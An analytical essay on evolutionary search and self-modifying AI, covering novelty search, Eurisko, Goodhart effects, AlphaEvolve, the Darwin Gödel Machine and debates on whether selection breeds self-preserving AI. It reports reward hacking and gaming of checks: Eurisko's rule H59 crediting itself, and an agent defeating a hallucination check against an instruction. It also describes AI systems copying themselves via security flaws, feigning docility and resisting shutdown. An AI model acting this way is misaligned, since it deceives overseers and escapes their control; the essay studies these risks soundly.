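This is novelty search, the method that got robots past the wall in the maze. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced it in 2008. A robot scores very little for stopping where several others already have, so selection favours robots that end up somewhere new, and eventually one reaches the target. Someone still has to decide which differences count as new, and the search still uses the target to decide when to stop.

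Sipper and colleagues ran each method 500 times on each of two mazes, with 200 controllers and at most 500 generations per run. A run succeeded if a robot got within two squares of the target.

| Method | Successes, easier maze | Successes, harder maze |
|---|---|---|
| Select for closeness to the target | 0 | 0 |
| Draw 100,000 controllers at random | 9 | 0 |
| Novelty search | 322 | 10 |
| SAFE | 328 | 17 |
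| Closeness and novelty, fixed equal weights | 307 | 17 |

On the easier maze, selecting for closeness did worse than not selecting at all.

SAFE, the researchers' own method, evolves the objective functions along with the controllers. Each objective function is a pair of weights, a and b, between 0 and 1, and it gives a controller the score

a × (1 / distance to target) + b × novelty

A population of 200 such pairs evolves beside the 200 controllers. Each controller receives the highest score that any pair gives it. Pairs survive by differing from other pairs, present and past, regardless of how well the controllers do. Sipper and colleagues had first tried rewarding pairs whose scores tracked closeness to the target, but the robots unsurprisingly got stuck in the same places as before, since closeness had misled the original search.

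In successful runs on the easier maze, a averaged 0.85 and b averaged 0.99. Both may be high because neither term can be negative, so large weights tend to give the highest score whether or not they work best in the maze. The researchers took the averages as a sign that evolution had found a fairly even balance between the two aims, but equal weights do not give the terms equal influence. A robot ten squares from the target gets only 0.1 from the distance term, while novelty is an average distance in whole squares. SAFE is probably close to novelty search with a slight pull towards the target, which would explain why it succeeds about as often as novelty search does.

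The version with fixed equal weights did about as well as SAFE, so there is no evidence here that evolving the objective function helped. Sipper and colleagues reply that SAFE has the harder task because it has to find the weights itself. That is fair, but people had already chosen the two terms, and one of them was known to work.

### Three ways of reaching one target

In the mazes, the search process determined whether a robot arrived. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses a model with a single best behaviour and no local optima to get stuck in. In that model, the search process mostly affects how long adaptation takes.

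Each individual in a large population chooses action A with probability f and action B otherwise. In each generation, the environment makes A succeed with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, and the outcome is the same for everyone. Individuals that chose the successful action have m offspring, and the others have none. A lineage in which everyone has the same f grows at an average logarithmic rate of

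log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f = p. Always choosing the likelier action would be fatal, because the whole lineage would die out the first time the other action succeeded. The growth that a lineage loses by having the wrong f, which Lo and Zhao call its growth regret, is

R(p, f) = p log(p / f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − f))

The environment then changes for good, and p jumps to a new value p*. A share q of the population already has f = p*, while everyone else still has the old value. Natural selection operates in all three versions of the model. In each generation it multiplies q by p* / F if A succeeds and by (1 − p*) / (1 − F) if B succeeds, where F is the population's average f. The versions differ in what happens to the f of the maladapted lineage:

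- Under *Darwinian* evolution it never changes.
- Under *Lamarckian* evolution, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. In each generation, f becomes f + λ(p* − f), where λ is the fraction of the gap that learning closes.
- Under *agent-directed* evolution, the agent first makes n variants of its behaviour. Variant j is f + ρU(p* − f), where U is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh for each variant, and ρ is the largest fraction of the gap that a variant can close. An outside evaluator picks the variant closest to p*, and the Lamarckian learning step follows.

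In the long run, regret shrinks exponentially under Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution. The Darwinian rate is 2Δ, where Δ is the regret of the old behaviour in the new environment. The Lamarckian rate is −2 log(1 − λ), which is faster than the Darwinian rate if λ > 1 − e^(−Δ). Agent-directed evolution adds 2G, where G is the average of −log(1 − ρU) for the best of the n variants.

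Lo and Zhao simulated a change in p from 0.4 to 0.6, with one individual in 10,000 adapted at the start, λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5. Cutting regret to 1% of its initial level took about 145 generations under Darwinian evolution and 22 under Lamarckian evolution. Agent-directed evolution took 6.2 generations with one variant and 3.9 with ten.

The assumptions guarantee that agent-directed evolution beats Lamarckian evolution, because it has the same learning step plus another step that always goes in the right direction. Most of the gain comes from making a single variant, with no selection among variants, which cuts the number of generations from 22 to 6.2. Choosing the best of ten saves only 2.3 more. Real variants often make things worse, as mutations in a germinal centre do. Making variants also takes effort. In the model, a generation with n variants takes 1 + cn units of effort, 1 for learning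 and c for each variant. If a variant takes as much effort as a round of learning, making just one per generation minimises the total effort at these settings.

Even with one peak, the three processes do not always reach the same result. The model has no mutation, so if nobody is adapted at the start, Darwinian evolution never reaches the peak, while the other two do. The results also differ when the evaluator is wrong. If it steers search and learning towards a value other than p*, the agent's lineage converges on that value, and making more variants gets it there sooner. Natural selection still depends on actual offspring, so the adapted lineage eventually takes over, but this can be very slow. If the evaluator aimed at 0.55 instead of 0.6 in the example above, the population's regret would shrink at about a sixteenth of the Darwinian rate.

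### Searches that change their own objectives

In SAFE, the weights could change, but people had chosen the two terms. Other work gives the search more freedom over its objectives than SAFE did, and much more than Organon did. Organon's agent could rewrite most of its search process but not the scoring function.

In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) evolve reward programs, pieces of code that score a simulated agent's behaviour. The system trains a separate policy (a rule for choosing actions) on each new reward, then tests every policy on every reward. A reward survives if its own policy scores higher on it than every other policy in the population and higher than random actions. A language model reads the results, chooses which surviving rewards to build on and describes the changes to make. A separately prompted model then writes the code. Nobody specifies a task. For a simulated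 running robot called Cheetah, the system produced rewards for galloping backwards, crawling low and jumping on the spot.

Bolouri and colleagues compared the full system with a version that lacked the planning model. The full system's final populations were about 1.8 times as diverse, but each version measured diversity using its own rewards, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A test on ten card-handling tasks, fixed before evolution began, is more informative. For each version, the team trained a controller to switch between fifteen evolved policies. After 10,000 practice episodes, the full system's controller had a win rate of 62% against policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes, compared with 53% for the version without planning. The episode counts exclude the evolution of the fifteen policies, and each version was run only three times.

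The physics, the training procedure and the survival rule stay fixed in Habitats. A reward survives only if a policy can learn to do well on it and no policy trained on another reward does better. The rule does not test whether the behaviour is useful to anyone. In one run, a policy trained on a reward called *The Composite Arithmetic Solver* outperformed several specialists on their own rewards, so those rewards disappeared from the population.

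Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes an agent that chooses its own goals while it learns. The agent picks a state g to aim for and gets a reward of 1 whenever it is there. Let V be the discounted reward that it will in fact earn on average, and V̂ its current estimate of V. At each step its prediction error is

δ = reward + γ × V̂(next state) − V̂(current state)

where γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. If you add up the discounted errors over time while holding the estimates fixed, the intermediate terms cancel, and the expected total is V − V̂ at the starting state. Gershman's agent picks goals that make this total large, which are goals it will do better at than it currently estimates. The total is zero for a goal it has mastered, because its estimate is then correct, so it moves on to something else.

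Gershman argues that such an agent could not easily cheat by declaring everything rewarding, because it would soon expect the reward and the errors would vanish. His paper is theoretical, with no simulations, and he says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm. An agent that knew V would just correct its estimate, so to choose goals this way it needs a separate way to predict how much it will improve.

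The rule for choosing goals stays fixed even as the goals change. Gershman points out that anyone can redescribe his agent as an ordinary one with a single fixed reward function by counting its current goal and other internal features as part of the state of the world. The other systems also have a fixed top-level rule. SAFE keeps weight pairs that differ from the rest, Frans and colleagues judged survival rules by the average score of the final population, and Habitats uses a test to decide which rewards survive. A designer could let the search revise that rule as well, but something would then have to decide which revisions to keep.

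Whether the fixed rule is the search's goal is a separate question. The rule may look nothing like what the system is visibly trying to do. Gershman's agent might learn to open a door one day and to climb a ladder the next, and an observer who correctly identified both goals might still not know that the rule behind them was about prediction errors.

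## What happens when a candidate raises the score without serving the goal?

Eurisko was an AI program that searched for useful heuristics, or rules of thumb, in fields such as circuit design, mathematics and a war game about naval fleets. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived it in 1976. Each rule and concept had a record that included a number called its Worth. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, the energy gun in the war game started with a Worth of 500 and fell to 100, while better weapons rose towards the maximum of 1,000. The record also named the concept's creator, which was always Lenat at first but increasingly the rule that had produced the concept.

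In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) describes H59, one of the first rules the program generated. It quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited, but couldn't see what the rule was doing so well. After watching it closely, he found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Worth was a proxy, an objective function that only partly agrees with the intended goal. A rule credited with many valuable conjectures was usually useful, but H59 got the credit without being useful. H59 was a short piece of code with no desire for credit. It wrote its name in a particular place, and Eurisko's scoring favoured rules whose names appeared there.

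Lenat found this kind of thing hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually moved a small part of the program to a protected "meta-level" that the rules could not change. This is his own account, and outsiders had little chance to check it because, according to LessWrong's page on Eurisko, the code stayed unpublished until his death in 2023.

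Eurisko could also do better on a measure without changing the scoring. One of its general rules was to replace a function with a faster one that often does the same job. In the programming language Lisp, EQUAL tests whether two things have the same contents, while the faster EQ tests whether they are the same object in memory. Eurisko replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its own code. This saved time whether or not the program still worked, and Lenat reports that most such changes were bugs, with an occasional real improvement.

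### Why sealing off the score was enough for Eurisko

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky accepts that Lenat's solution to H59 worked, and thinks it would probably work in the early stages of any AI. Eurisko changed its code with very little ability to predict the results, so it came across H59 almost by chance. A system like that is unlikely to find a way around a barrier, and Lenat was there to notice if it did.

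He did not think sealing off the goal system was viable in the long term, partly because a more capable AI will need to improve the code that represents its goals, and a permanent seal prevents good changes along with bad ones. He also rejected any safety measure that depends on the AI having limited intelligence, since it will fail once the AI becomes more intelligent.

His alternative was a ban that the AI understands. The AI treats any change that refers explicitly to its goal system as possibly harmful, and makes no such change until it is intelligent enough to predict the consequences. At first this has the same effect as Lenat's seal. But the ban rests on a prediction that such changes are probably bad, so the AI can relax it as its predictions improve, which is also when it starts to need the flexibility. An AI that can look far enough ahead will see that inflating the estimated value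 of one subgoal would interfere with its other goals, and will have no reason to do it.

This argument assumes that a single decision process judges every change by its predicted effect on the AI's top-level goals. Eurisko had no such process, because its rules gained or lost influence according to their Worth. A much more capable agent could still run a search like Eurisko's that keeps whatever scores well. The agent's understanding of the goal would then protect it only if it used that understanding to check what the search keeps.

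### How selection inflates a score

A score can mislead even when no candidate interferes with it. Suppose each candidate has a true value V, which is how well it serves the intended goal, and the evaluator reports

U = V + E

where E is an error. Let V and E be independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors are fair, in the sense that they raise scores as often as they lower them.

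The standard deviation of the score U is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. Since the true value V and the error E have the same variance, each accounts on average for half of any given score. The winner's true value is therefore about 2.3, and the other 2.3 is error.

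The search was still worth running, because a candidate picked at random has a true value of 0 on average. With a perfect evaluator, it would have found a candidate worth about 3.2. But an agent that trusted the winning score would overestimate the winner's true value by a factor of two. The errors average zero across all candidates but are positive on average among the top scorers, because a positive error helps a candidate reach the top.

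With a noisier evaluator, less of the score is real. If σ_V and σ_E are the standard deviations of V and E, the average true value of a candidate that scores u is

u × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²)

When the errors vary three times as much as the true values, the best of 1,000 scores about 10 and is worth about 1.

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows a gap of this kind. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran its search on only 50 of Polyglot's tasks, where the best agent scored 38.0% and the original agent 14.0%. On the full benchmark, the two agents scored 30.7% and 14.2%, as given earlier. The original agent did about equally well on both sets, so the 50 tasks were probably not much easier than the rest. About 7 points of the best agent's score on the 50 tasks seem to have come from luck or from features that suited those tasks.

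### Errors with heavy tails

With normal errors, testing more candidates always helps, if more and more slowly. That can change when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare but not nearly as rare as under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a theorem about an agent that accepts only candidates with U at or above a threshold t. (They write X for the error.) It has three conditions:

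- V and E are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- E is *subexponential*: for large x, the sum of two independent errors exceeds x about twice as often as a single error does. A very large total is then almost always due to one enormous error and not to two fairly large ones.
- V has a thinner tail than E, so that for some p > 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(E > t) approaches 0 as t grows.

Under these conditions, as t rises, the average true value of the accepted candidates approaches the average for all candidates, so extremely strong selection ends up no better than picking at random. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

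A companion theorem covers light-tailed errors. If the true value V and the error E are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and P(E > t + 1) / P(E > t) approaches 0 as t grows, then the average true value of accepted candidates grows without bound. Normally distributed errors meet the condition on this ratio.

Keeping the best of n candidates behaves in much the same way, because the winning score rises with n. The table compares normal errors with heavy-tailed errors, which have the density 2 / (π(1 + e²)²) and meet the theorem's conditions. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and V is normal in both cases.

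| Number of candidates | Winner's average true value, normal errors | Winner's average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.06 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the highest-scoring of a million candidates scores about 81 on average, and nearly all of that score is error. A larger search is more likely to include a candidate whose error outweighs any real difference in quality. An evaluator with an exploitable flaw can behave like this, since it may score almost every candidate nearly correctly but make very large errors on the few that hit the flaw.

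Whether the error is independent of the true value, V, matters as much as whether its tails are heavy. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which candidates with V between −1 and 1 get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, while the evaluator scores all other candidates exactly. The errors average zero at every level of V and are not heavy-tailed. But a score of 6 almost always belongs to a mediocre candidate, because an error of three standard deviations is far more common than a true value of 6. The winner's true value does not grow, however hard the agent selects. Kwa and colleagues say it tends to 0. The limit is actually 1, because mediocre candidates with V near 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach a high score, but this doesn't affect their point.

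Kwa and colleagues suspect that real evaluators have this problem. In earlier work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, optimising language models against a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people will prefer) eventually made the answers worse. The two reward models that Kwa's team examined seemed to have light tails, so heavy-tailed errors are not the obvious explanation. The team thinks it more likely that whatever produces a large error also tends to make an answer bad.

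### Flaws that evolved programs have found

In 2016, Clark and Amodei described a reinforcement learning agent that got a high score in a racing video game without completing the course. Evolutionary systems that write code can produce a much wider range of candidates, and several groups have recently reported that these systems exploit their evaluators.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues found a clear case when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine on a different problem. Given a very long input, the language model inside their agents would sometimes write out a made-up tool call and its results instead of using the tool. They used three programming tasks to score each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it prevented this. One agent reached 1.67 by reducing the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of modification, but it had defeated the check without fixing the fault, even though an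 instruction ruled out the change it made.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents while they were modifying themselves. They report that this sort of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible, but don't give rates. An agent could still cheat with the code hidden because the check relied on evidence that the agent's own code supplied. A search that kept only the top scorer would have chosen the agent that cheated over the one that had made real progress.

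*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which reports on trying AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, also describes a "cheating phenomenon". Some loopholes came from approximate checking. A problem may require a function to be positive everywhere, but a program can test only a finite number of points. If it tests every multiple of 0.01, the function 1 − 3 sin²(100πx) passes because it equals 1 at all those points, even though it falls to −2 halfway between them. Other loopholes came from evaluators that relied on the judgements of cheap, unreliable language models. The search also sometimes moved toward trivial solutions that met the stated conditions but were of no interest.

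*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports a similar problem in algebraic geometry. Mathematicians repeatedly apply an operation called a blow-up to remove a shape's singular points, such as sharp corners or self-crossings. The project used AlphaEvolve to look for a quantity that keeps falling during this process, which would help show that the shape is getting simpler. In the first few runs, candidates used information that happened to reveal how far the process had gone, such as the number of exceptional divisors (pieces that blow-ups add to the shape) created so far. A quantity that falls as such a count rises is easy to build but shows nothing about the geometry. The most time-consuming part of the project was revising the set-up until it matched the mathematical goal.

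Such programs are common enough that Oved and colleagues had to set them aside when they compared evolution with independent tries.

None of these cases requires a candidate with aims. The function that dips below zero between test points has none, and it would win because the evaluator checks only those points. The Darwin Gödel Machine is less clear-cut, because a language model wrote the change that defeated the check, and people can disagree about whether the model was trying to cheat. Either way, the agent's high score made it a favoured parent for later agents. Candidates that do pursue their own goals are a further problem that better evaluators alone may not solve.

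### What the remedies cost

Lenat's remedy, protected scoring, is still in use. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could not edit the rules that decided which agents to keep, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that future systems might have an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. But protection stops only direct changes to the scoring code. It can't correct a rule that was wrong from the start, stop candidates from altering the evidence that the rule uses, or prevent damage outside the score. For example, Eurisko once produced a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted, though luckily this rule was also machine-made and was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

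Fresh tests remove the luck from a score. In the example with normal errors, a second, independent test of the winner would give its true value, 2.3, on average. If the agent tests all 1,000 candidates twice and averages the results, the winner's true value rises from 2.3 to about 2.6. Using the extra tests on 1,000 new candidates instead would raise it only to about 2.4.

Running the same evaluator again will not expose an exploit, because it will repeat the same mistake. The new test has to differ in a way that avoids that mistake. Zhang, Hu and colleagues changed the language model inside the best agent from the SWE-bench run. The agent scored 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the original agent, and 33.0% with o3-mini, compared with 23.0%. So the improvements did not depend on one model's quirks. They transferred less well between benchmarks. The best agent from the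 Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, 4.5 points above the original agent, while evolving on SWE-bench itself had brought a gain of 30 points.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a similar shortfall. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The evolved programs improved on the starting program by less on test data than their results during the search had suggested.

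Held-out tests have two drawbacks. The agent can't use their examples to guide the search, and the tests become less reliable each time the agent uses them to choose between candidates, because this makes them part of the objective function.

A candidate cannot pass an exact verifier by luck. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that acceptance by a reliable verifier is strong evidence for a result, but that relying on verifiers limits science to fields that have them, such as algorithms and formal proofs. Even within mathematics, their use is limited. AlphaEvolve found new examples of Kakeya sets (sets of points containing a line in every direction) in finite spaces of three, four and five dimensions. For three dimensions, one AI system wrote a proof and another translated it into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. The four-dimensional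 proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult to translate, so mathematicians checked it by hand, as they did for five dimensions.

A verifier also checks only what it was set up to check. The deterministic evaluator in the blow-up project made no random errors, but at first it tested for the wrong thing.

An exact pass-or-fail rule can be a poor guide for a search. One AlphaEvolve problem is to find how many cylinders can all touch one another. The search went faster and further with a score based on the distances between cylinders than with the obvious score, which is the number of touching cylinders with illegal arrangements ruled out. The distance score helps because it rewards arrangements that come closer to touching. An agent can get some of the benefits of both kinds of score by searching with a forgiving one and applying a strict test before it accepts anything. *EPOCH* (2026)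 builds a system around this separation. The system specifies what evidence a candidate needs to count as a discovery, and keeps rejected lines of work available to the search. Someone still has to build specialised validators for each field to do the checking.

The remaining option is weaker selection. In the table, cutting the candidates from 1,000 to 100 lowers true value by about 0.5 if the errors are normal and raises it by about 0.6 if they are heavy-tailed. It is hard to tell which case applies, because the errors that matter most are too rare to show up in an ordinary sample. Kwa and colleagues took tens of thousands of samples and also used an optimiser to search for extreme rewards. They found only modest ones, but they could search only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible texts.

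Developers of language models often weaken selection with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. If P and Q are the probabilities that the trained and starting models give to each output, the divergence is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all outputs. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when rewards under the starting model are heavy-tailed. In that case, there are always models with an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. Such a model behaves almost exactly like the starting model, but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous reward. If true value is light-tailed, the new model will be hardly any better than the starting one. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such models, and Kwa and colleagues think it probably won't.

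Capping the reward would rule out extreme scores, but sometimes an outcome's true value is extreme. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where a few huge gains and losses can matter more than everything else. A capped reward would not reflect how large they are.

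## Does selection give its products a drive to survive and reproduce?

Natural selection produced animals that flee danger, compete for food and sometimes kill their rivals' young. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it will have a similar effect on AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and his argument starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

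- **Variation:** individuals differ. Hendrycks expects many different AI systems, because companies, armies and private users want different things.
- **Retention:** later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers adapt existing models and reuse their designs and training data, and Hendrycks notes that exact copying isn't necessary.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread more than others. Companies imitate the AI systems that sell and drop those that don't.

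AI development meets all three conditions, so natural selection applies to it. Hendrycks adds that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that competition between companies and between countries may let this tendency outweigh developers' safety measures. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the individual intends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI that puts people out of work as selfish even if it doesn't know what a human is. This definition is so broad that it would also cover a steam drill that replaces workers. Traits that help an AI spread need not include any drive to survive.

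Some of Hendrycks's examples come closer to a drive. In one, a company is more likely to switch off an AI that is easy to switch off than one tied into its daily operations, so the second kind spreads. In another, an AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", and may do better for its owner.

Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) complained that the argument was purely verbal, although evolutionary biology is full of formal models. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites in support of the three conditions, is a good place to start. Let z be the strength of some trait in an individual, w the number of copies or descendants it leaves, W the average of w, and d the change in the trait between parent and offspring. Then, from one generation to the next,

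change in average z = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × d) / W

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. Selection therefore spreads a drive to survive only if individuals that have it tend to leave more copies. The second term, an average over all parents, covers mutation and anything else that alters the trait as it is passed on. The equation is the same whether a predator, a customer or a programmer's test determines w.

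### The chess tournament

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* describes a case in which a drive to survive and reproduce would not spread. Someone makes many copies of an AI, mutates them blindly, and keeps and copies the ones that play chess best. Yudkowsky thinks this would produce an instinct for preserving pawns, rather than the instinct for self-preservation and desire to reproduce that he complains people expect from anything called "evolution". Opponents threaten pawns in every game, but only losing threatens the program's own code. A program that guarded its memory would win no more games than one that didn't, so the covariance between guarding memory and being copied would be zero.

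A desire to reproduce would not help an AI win either. An AI that wants to reproduce, and works out that winning is the only way to do it, plays the same moves as an AI that only wants to win. Yudkowsky expects blind mutation to reduce any starting goal to the simplest one that still wins games, which is "Win at chess". An AI that started out wanting to help people would lose that goal in the same way. The winner might have no drive to survive, but it would also have lost everything its makers cared about other than winning.

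More generally, features that the tests do not reward disappear under blind selection, because mutations keep breaking them and the copies in which they still work have no advantage. If 1% of copies lose such a feature in each generation, 37% still have it after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. The feature disappears faster if it also uses computation that could go into chess.

A test can preserve a feature if failing it reduces a program's offspring enough. Suppose mutation breaks the feature in a fraction u of copies, and programs without it leave a fraction s fewer offspring. The share of programs without the feature then settles at u/s. With u at 1% and s at 5%, a fifth of the population lacks the feature, and if s is smaller than u, the feature eventually vanishes. The test must also cover the right situations. A program tested for honesty only in chess commentary could lose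 its honesty everywhere else. Yudkowsky doubted that any set of tests could be as varied as the real world, so he expected that blind evolution would always eventually erode such context-dependent behaviour.

All this assumes that the variation is blind. A designer who understands a feature can avoid breaking it even if no test would reveal the loss. The language models that write the variations in AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine understand some of what they edit, so they may preserve useful features that aren't tested. They may also introduce traits that nobody selected for. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that apparent deception and blackmail by language models come largely from imitating human writing. If he is right, a model could act as if it wanted to survive without any selection for survival.

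### A parent that screens its own variants

Yudkowsky imagined an AI that holds a tournament among its own copies and has to keep its goal intact throughout. He doubted that breeding whole AIs was worthwhile, but assumed for the sake of argument that it was the only way to make them much more intelligent.

In his example, the AI gets a thousand new chips and makes a hundred copies of itself, with ten chips each. In each round it keeps the best twelve, breeds them in 78 pairings (including each with itself) and adds mutated copies of the best ten, which brings the total back to a hundred. At first the copies share its goal, and they compete because they expect the next generation to serve that goal better.

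Since a mutation might damage the goal, the AI screens new variants twice before they compete. The first screening uses a tenth of the AI's available capacity and should catch every harmful mutation by itself. The second uses all of that capacity. If it catches one the first missed, the AI treats this as a mock catastrophe and abandons the tournament. Yudkowsky expected about a thousand such warnings for every harmful mutation that got past both screenings.

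Let q be the chance that the second screening misses a harmful mutation that the first has missed. If there are a thousand warnings per disaster, q is about 0.001. If q is 0.9, nine times out of ten the first harmful mutation to pass the first screening also passes the second, so there is no warning.

Yudkowsky expected q to be small because he thought most damage would be blatant, and the subtler the damage, the rarer it would be. But both screenings depend on the same AI's understanding of its goal. If it doesn't recognise some change as damage, more computation may not help. He therefore assumed a fairly mature AI that already understood its goal and its own workings. He also expected roughly ten minor, detectable failures before a catastrophic one.

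The screening is least reliable when damage to the goal improves the score. If one variant in a hundred has damage that the screening missed and leaves twice as many offspring as the others, its descendants will outnumber all the rest within seven rounds. Yudkowsky recognised this danger, but thought it "unlikely verging on the absurd" that a community of such AIs would let many hidden failures build up. They could keep copies of the original AI and compare later generations with it. Even so, his main advice was not to use directed evolution, which he judged substantially less safe than an AI improving itself.

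### Breeding and domestication

The AI in Yudkowsky's example can read its own design. AI developers today are more like animal breeders, who judge mostly by behaviour. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?*, their reply to Hendrycks, that breeding is the better comparison.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or didn't breed from them. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. They say Lewontin's three conditions cover any kind of selection, including breeding, but Hendrycks's claim about selfishness is true only of blind selection. In an appendix, Hendrycks says the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical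 importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether the conditions hold, but argue that it strongly affects which traits spread.

They place AI in a *Darwinian space*, an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Each dimension is one way a population can be more or less like a standard case of natural selection. The dimensions include how accurately individuals are copied, how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in traits, and how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck. AI development is far from the standard case on several dimensions. Companies borrow from one another, which mixes their systems' lines of descent, and engineers make large, planned changes. Most importantly, people decide which systems to keep.

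Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this test AI is domesticated, because GPT-5 did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems to kill. But as Boudry (2025) points out in *The Selfish Machine*, even an army has no use for a weapon that pursues its own aims and turns on its maker.

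Boudry also mentions that cattle, sheep and pigs still fight for their lives after thousands of years of domestication. This is consistent with the chess example, because farm animals inherited the instinct from wild ancestors, and an animal that ignores danger is still less likely to live long enough to breed. The chess programs had no wild ancestors and don't face these dangers.

Hendrycks can answer that breeders in a competitive market don't get the AI they would choose on reflection. He points to the shift from Deep Blue, a chess program whose rules people could inspect, to neural networks that their makers do not fully understand. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying and nuclear power became safer despite competition, because customers and regulators punished accidents. That comparison is weaker for AI that is hard to switch off, the kind Hendrycks describes. A plane crash is obvious,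 but a company may notice that it depends on an AI only when it tries to remove it.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), two biologists and an AI researcher, give a different answer in *Reply to Boudry*, where they defend their earlier paper warning about AI that can evolve. That paper's abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They worry that breeder scenarios could turn into ecosystem ones. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, breeders have selected plants and animals for traits that don't affect human control, whereas developers will select AI for cognitive ability, which may weaken that control.

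Boudry's counter-example is that chess computers have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. This shows that greater ability doesn't by itself produce a wish to escape, but it is poor evidence about systems that write code and use the internet, because a chess computer can only play chess.

Müller and colleagues also argue that tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, a system that fails on average three times in 10,000 uses has about a 5% chance of passing 10,000 independent tests without a failure, and would then fail about 300 times in a million uses. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders always judged by behaviour, and bred dogs for millennia without understanding genetics. But one bad dog can do only limited harm, so breeders could safely learn from their mistakes.

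An AI that understood how people were selecting it might also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich object that this assumes the AI already has selfish aims to hide, so pretending can't explain where those aims came from. The objection is sound, but an AI could still pretend to be docile if training had already given it aims of its own by some route other than selection for survival.

### Who or what decides which systems get copied

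In Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs, nobody scores the candidates. As Boudry describes it, the programs compete for memory and processing time. Over many generations, parasites appeared, then parasites of the parasites, along with deception and arms races. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, tests that people chose largely determine which agents get descendants, so an agent would gain nothing by wanting descendants.

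The difference is easy to write down. Let a be the number of copies that an outside scorer grants an individual, and b the number that exist for other reasons, for example because the individual copied itself or avoided deletion. Then w = a + b, and

Cov(w, z) = Cov(a, z) + Cov(b, z)

Let z be a system's tendency to preserve itself. In the chess tournament, b is zero and the tendency doesn't help a program win, so selection doesn't spread it. In Tierra, a is zero and persistence is the measure of success, so selection favours any self-preserving behaviour that works. In commercial AI, both a and b can matter. Developers may reject systems that resist being switched off, which makes the first covariance negative, but the tendency can still spread if it gains more copies through b than it loses through a.

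Protecting the scoring also matters, as Eurisko showed when its rule H59 credited itself with other rules' discoveries. If a chess program could alter the results or copy itself into the next round, selection would favour programs that did so, and winning at chess would matter less.

In effect, Boudry holds that b is close to zero for today's AI. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction, and others in which they did so by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour. Besides copying, selection needs inherited differences that affect how many copies survive. But self-copying would allow selection to begin without a human scorer, and attempts to delete the copies would then favour those hardest to find. Boudry agrees that self-copying AI should probably be banned and that some will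 eventually escape. He expects something like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner.

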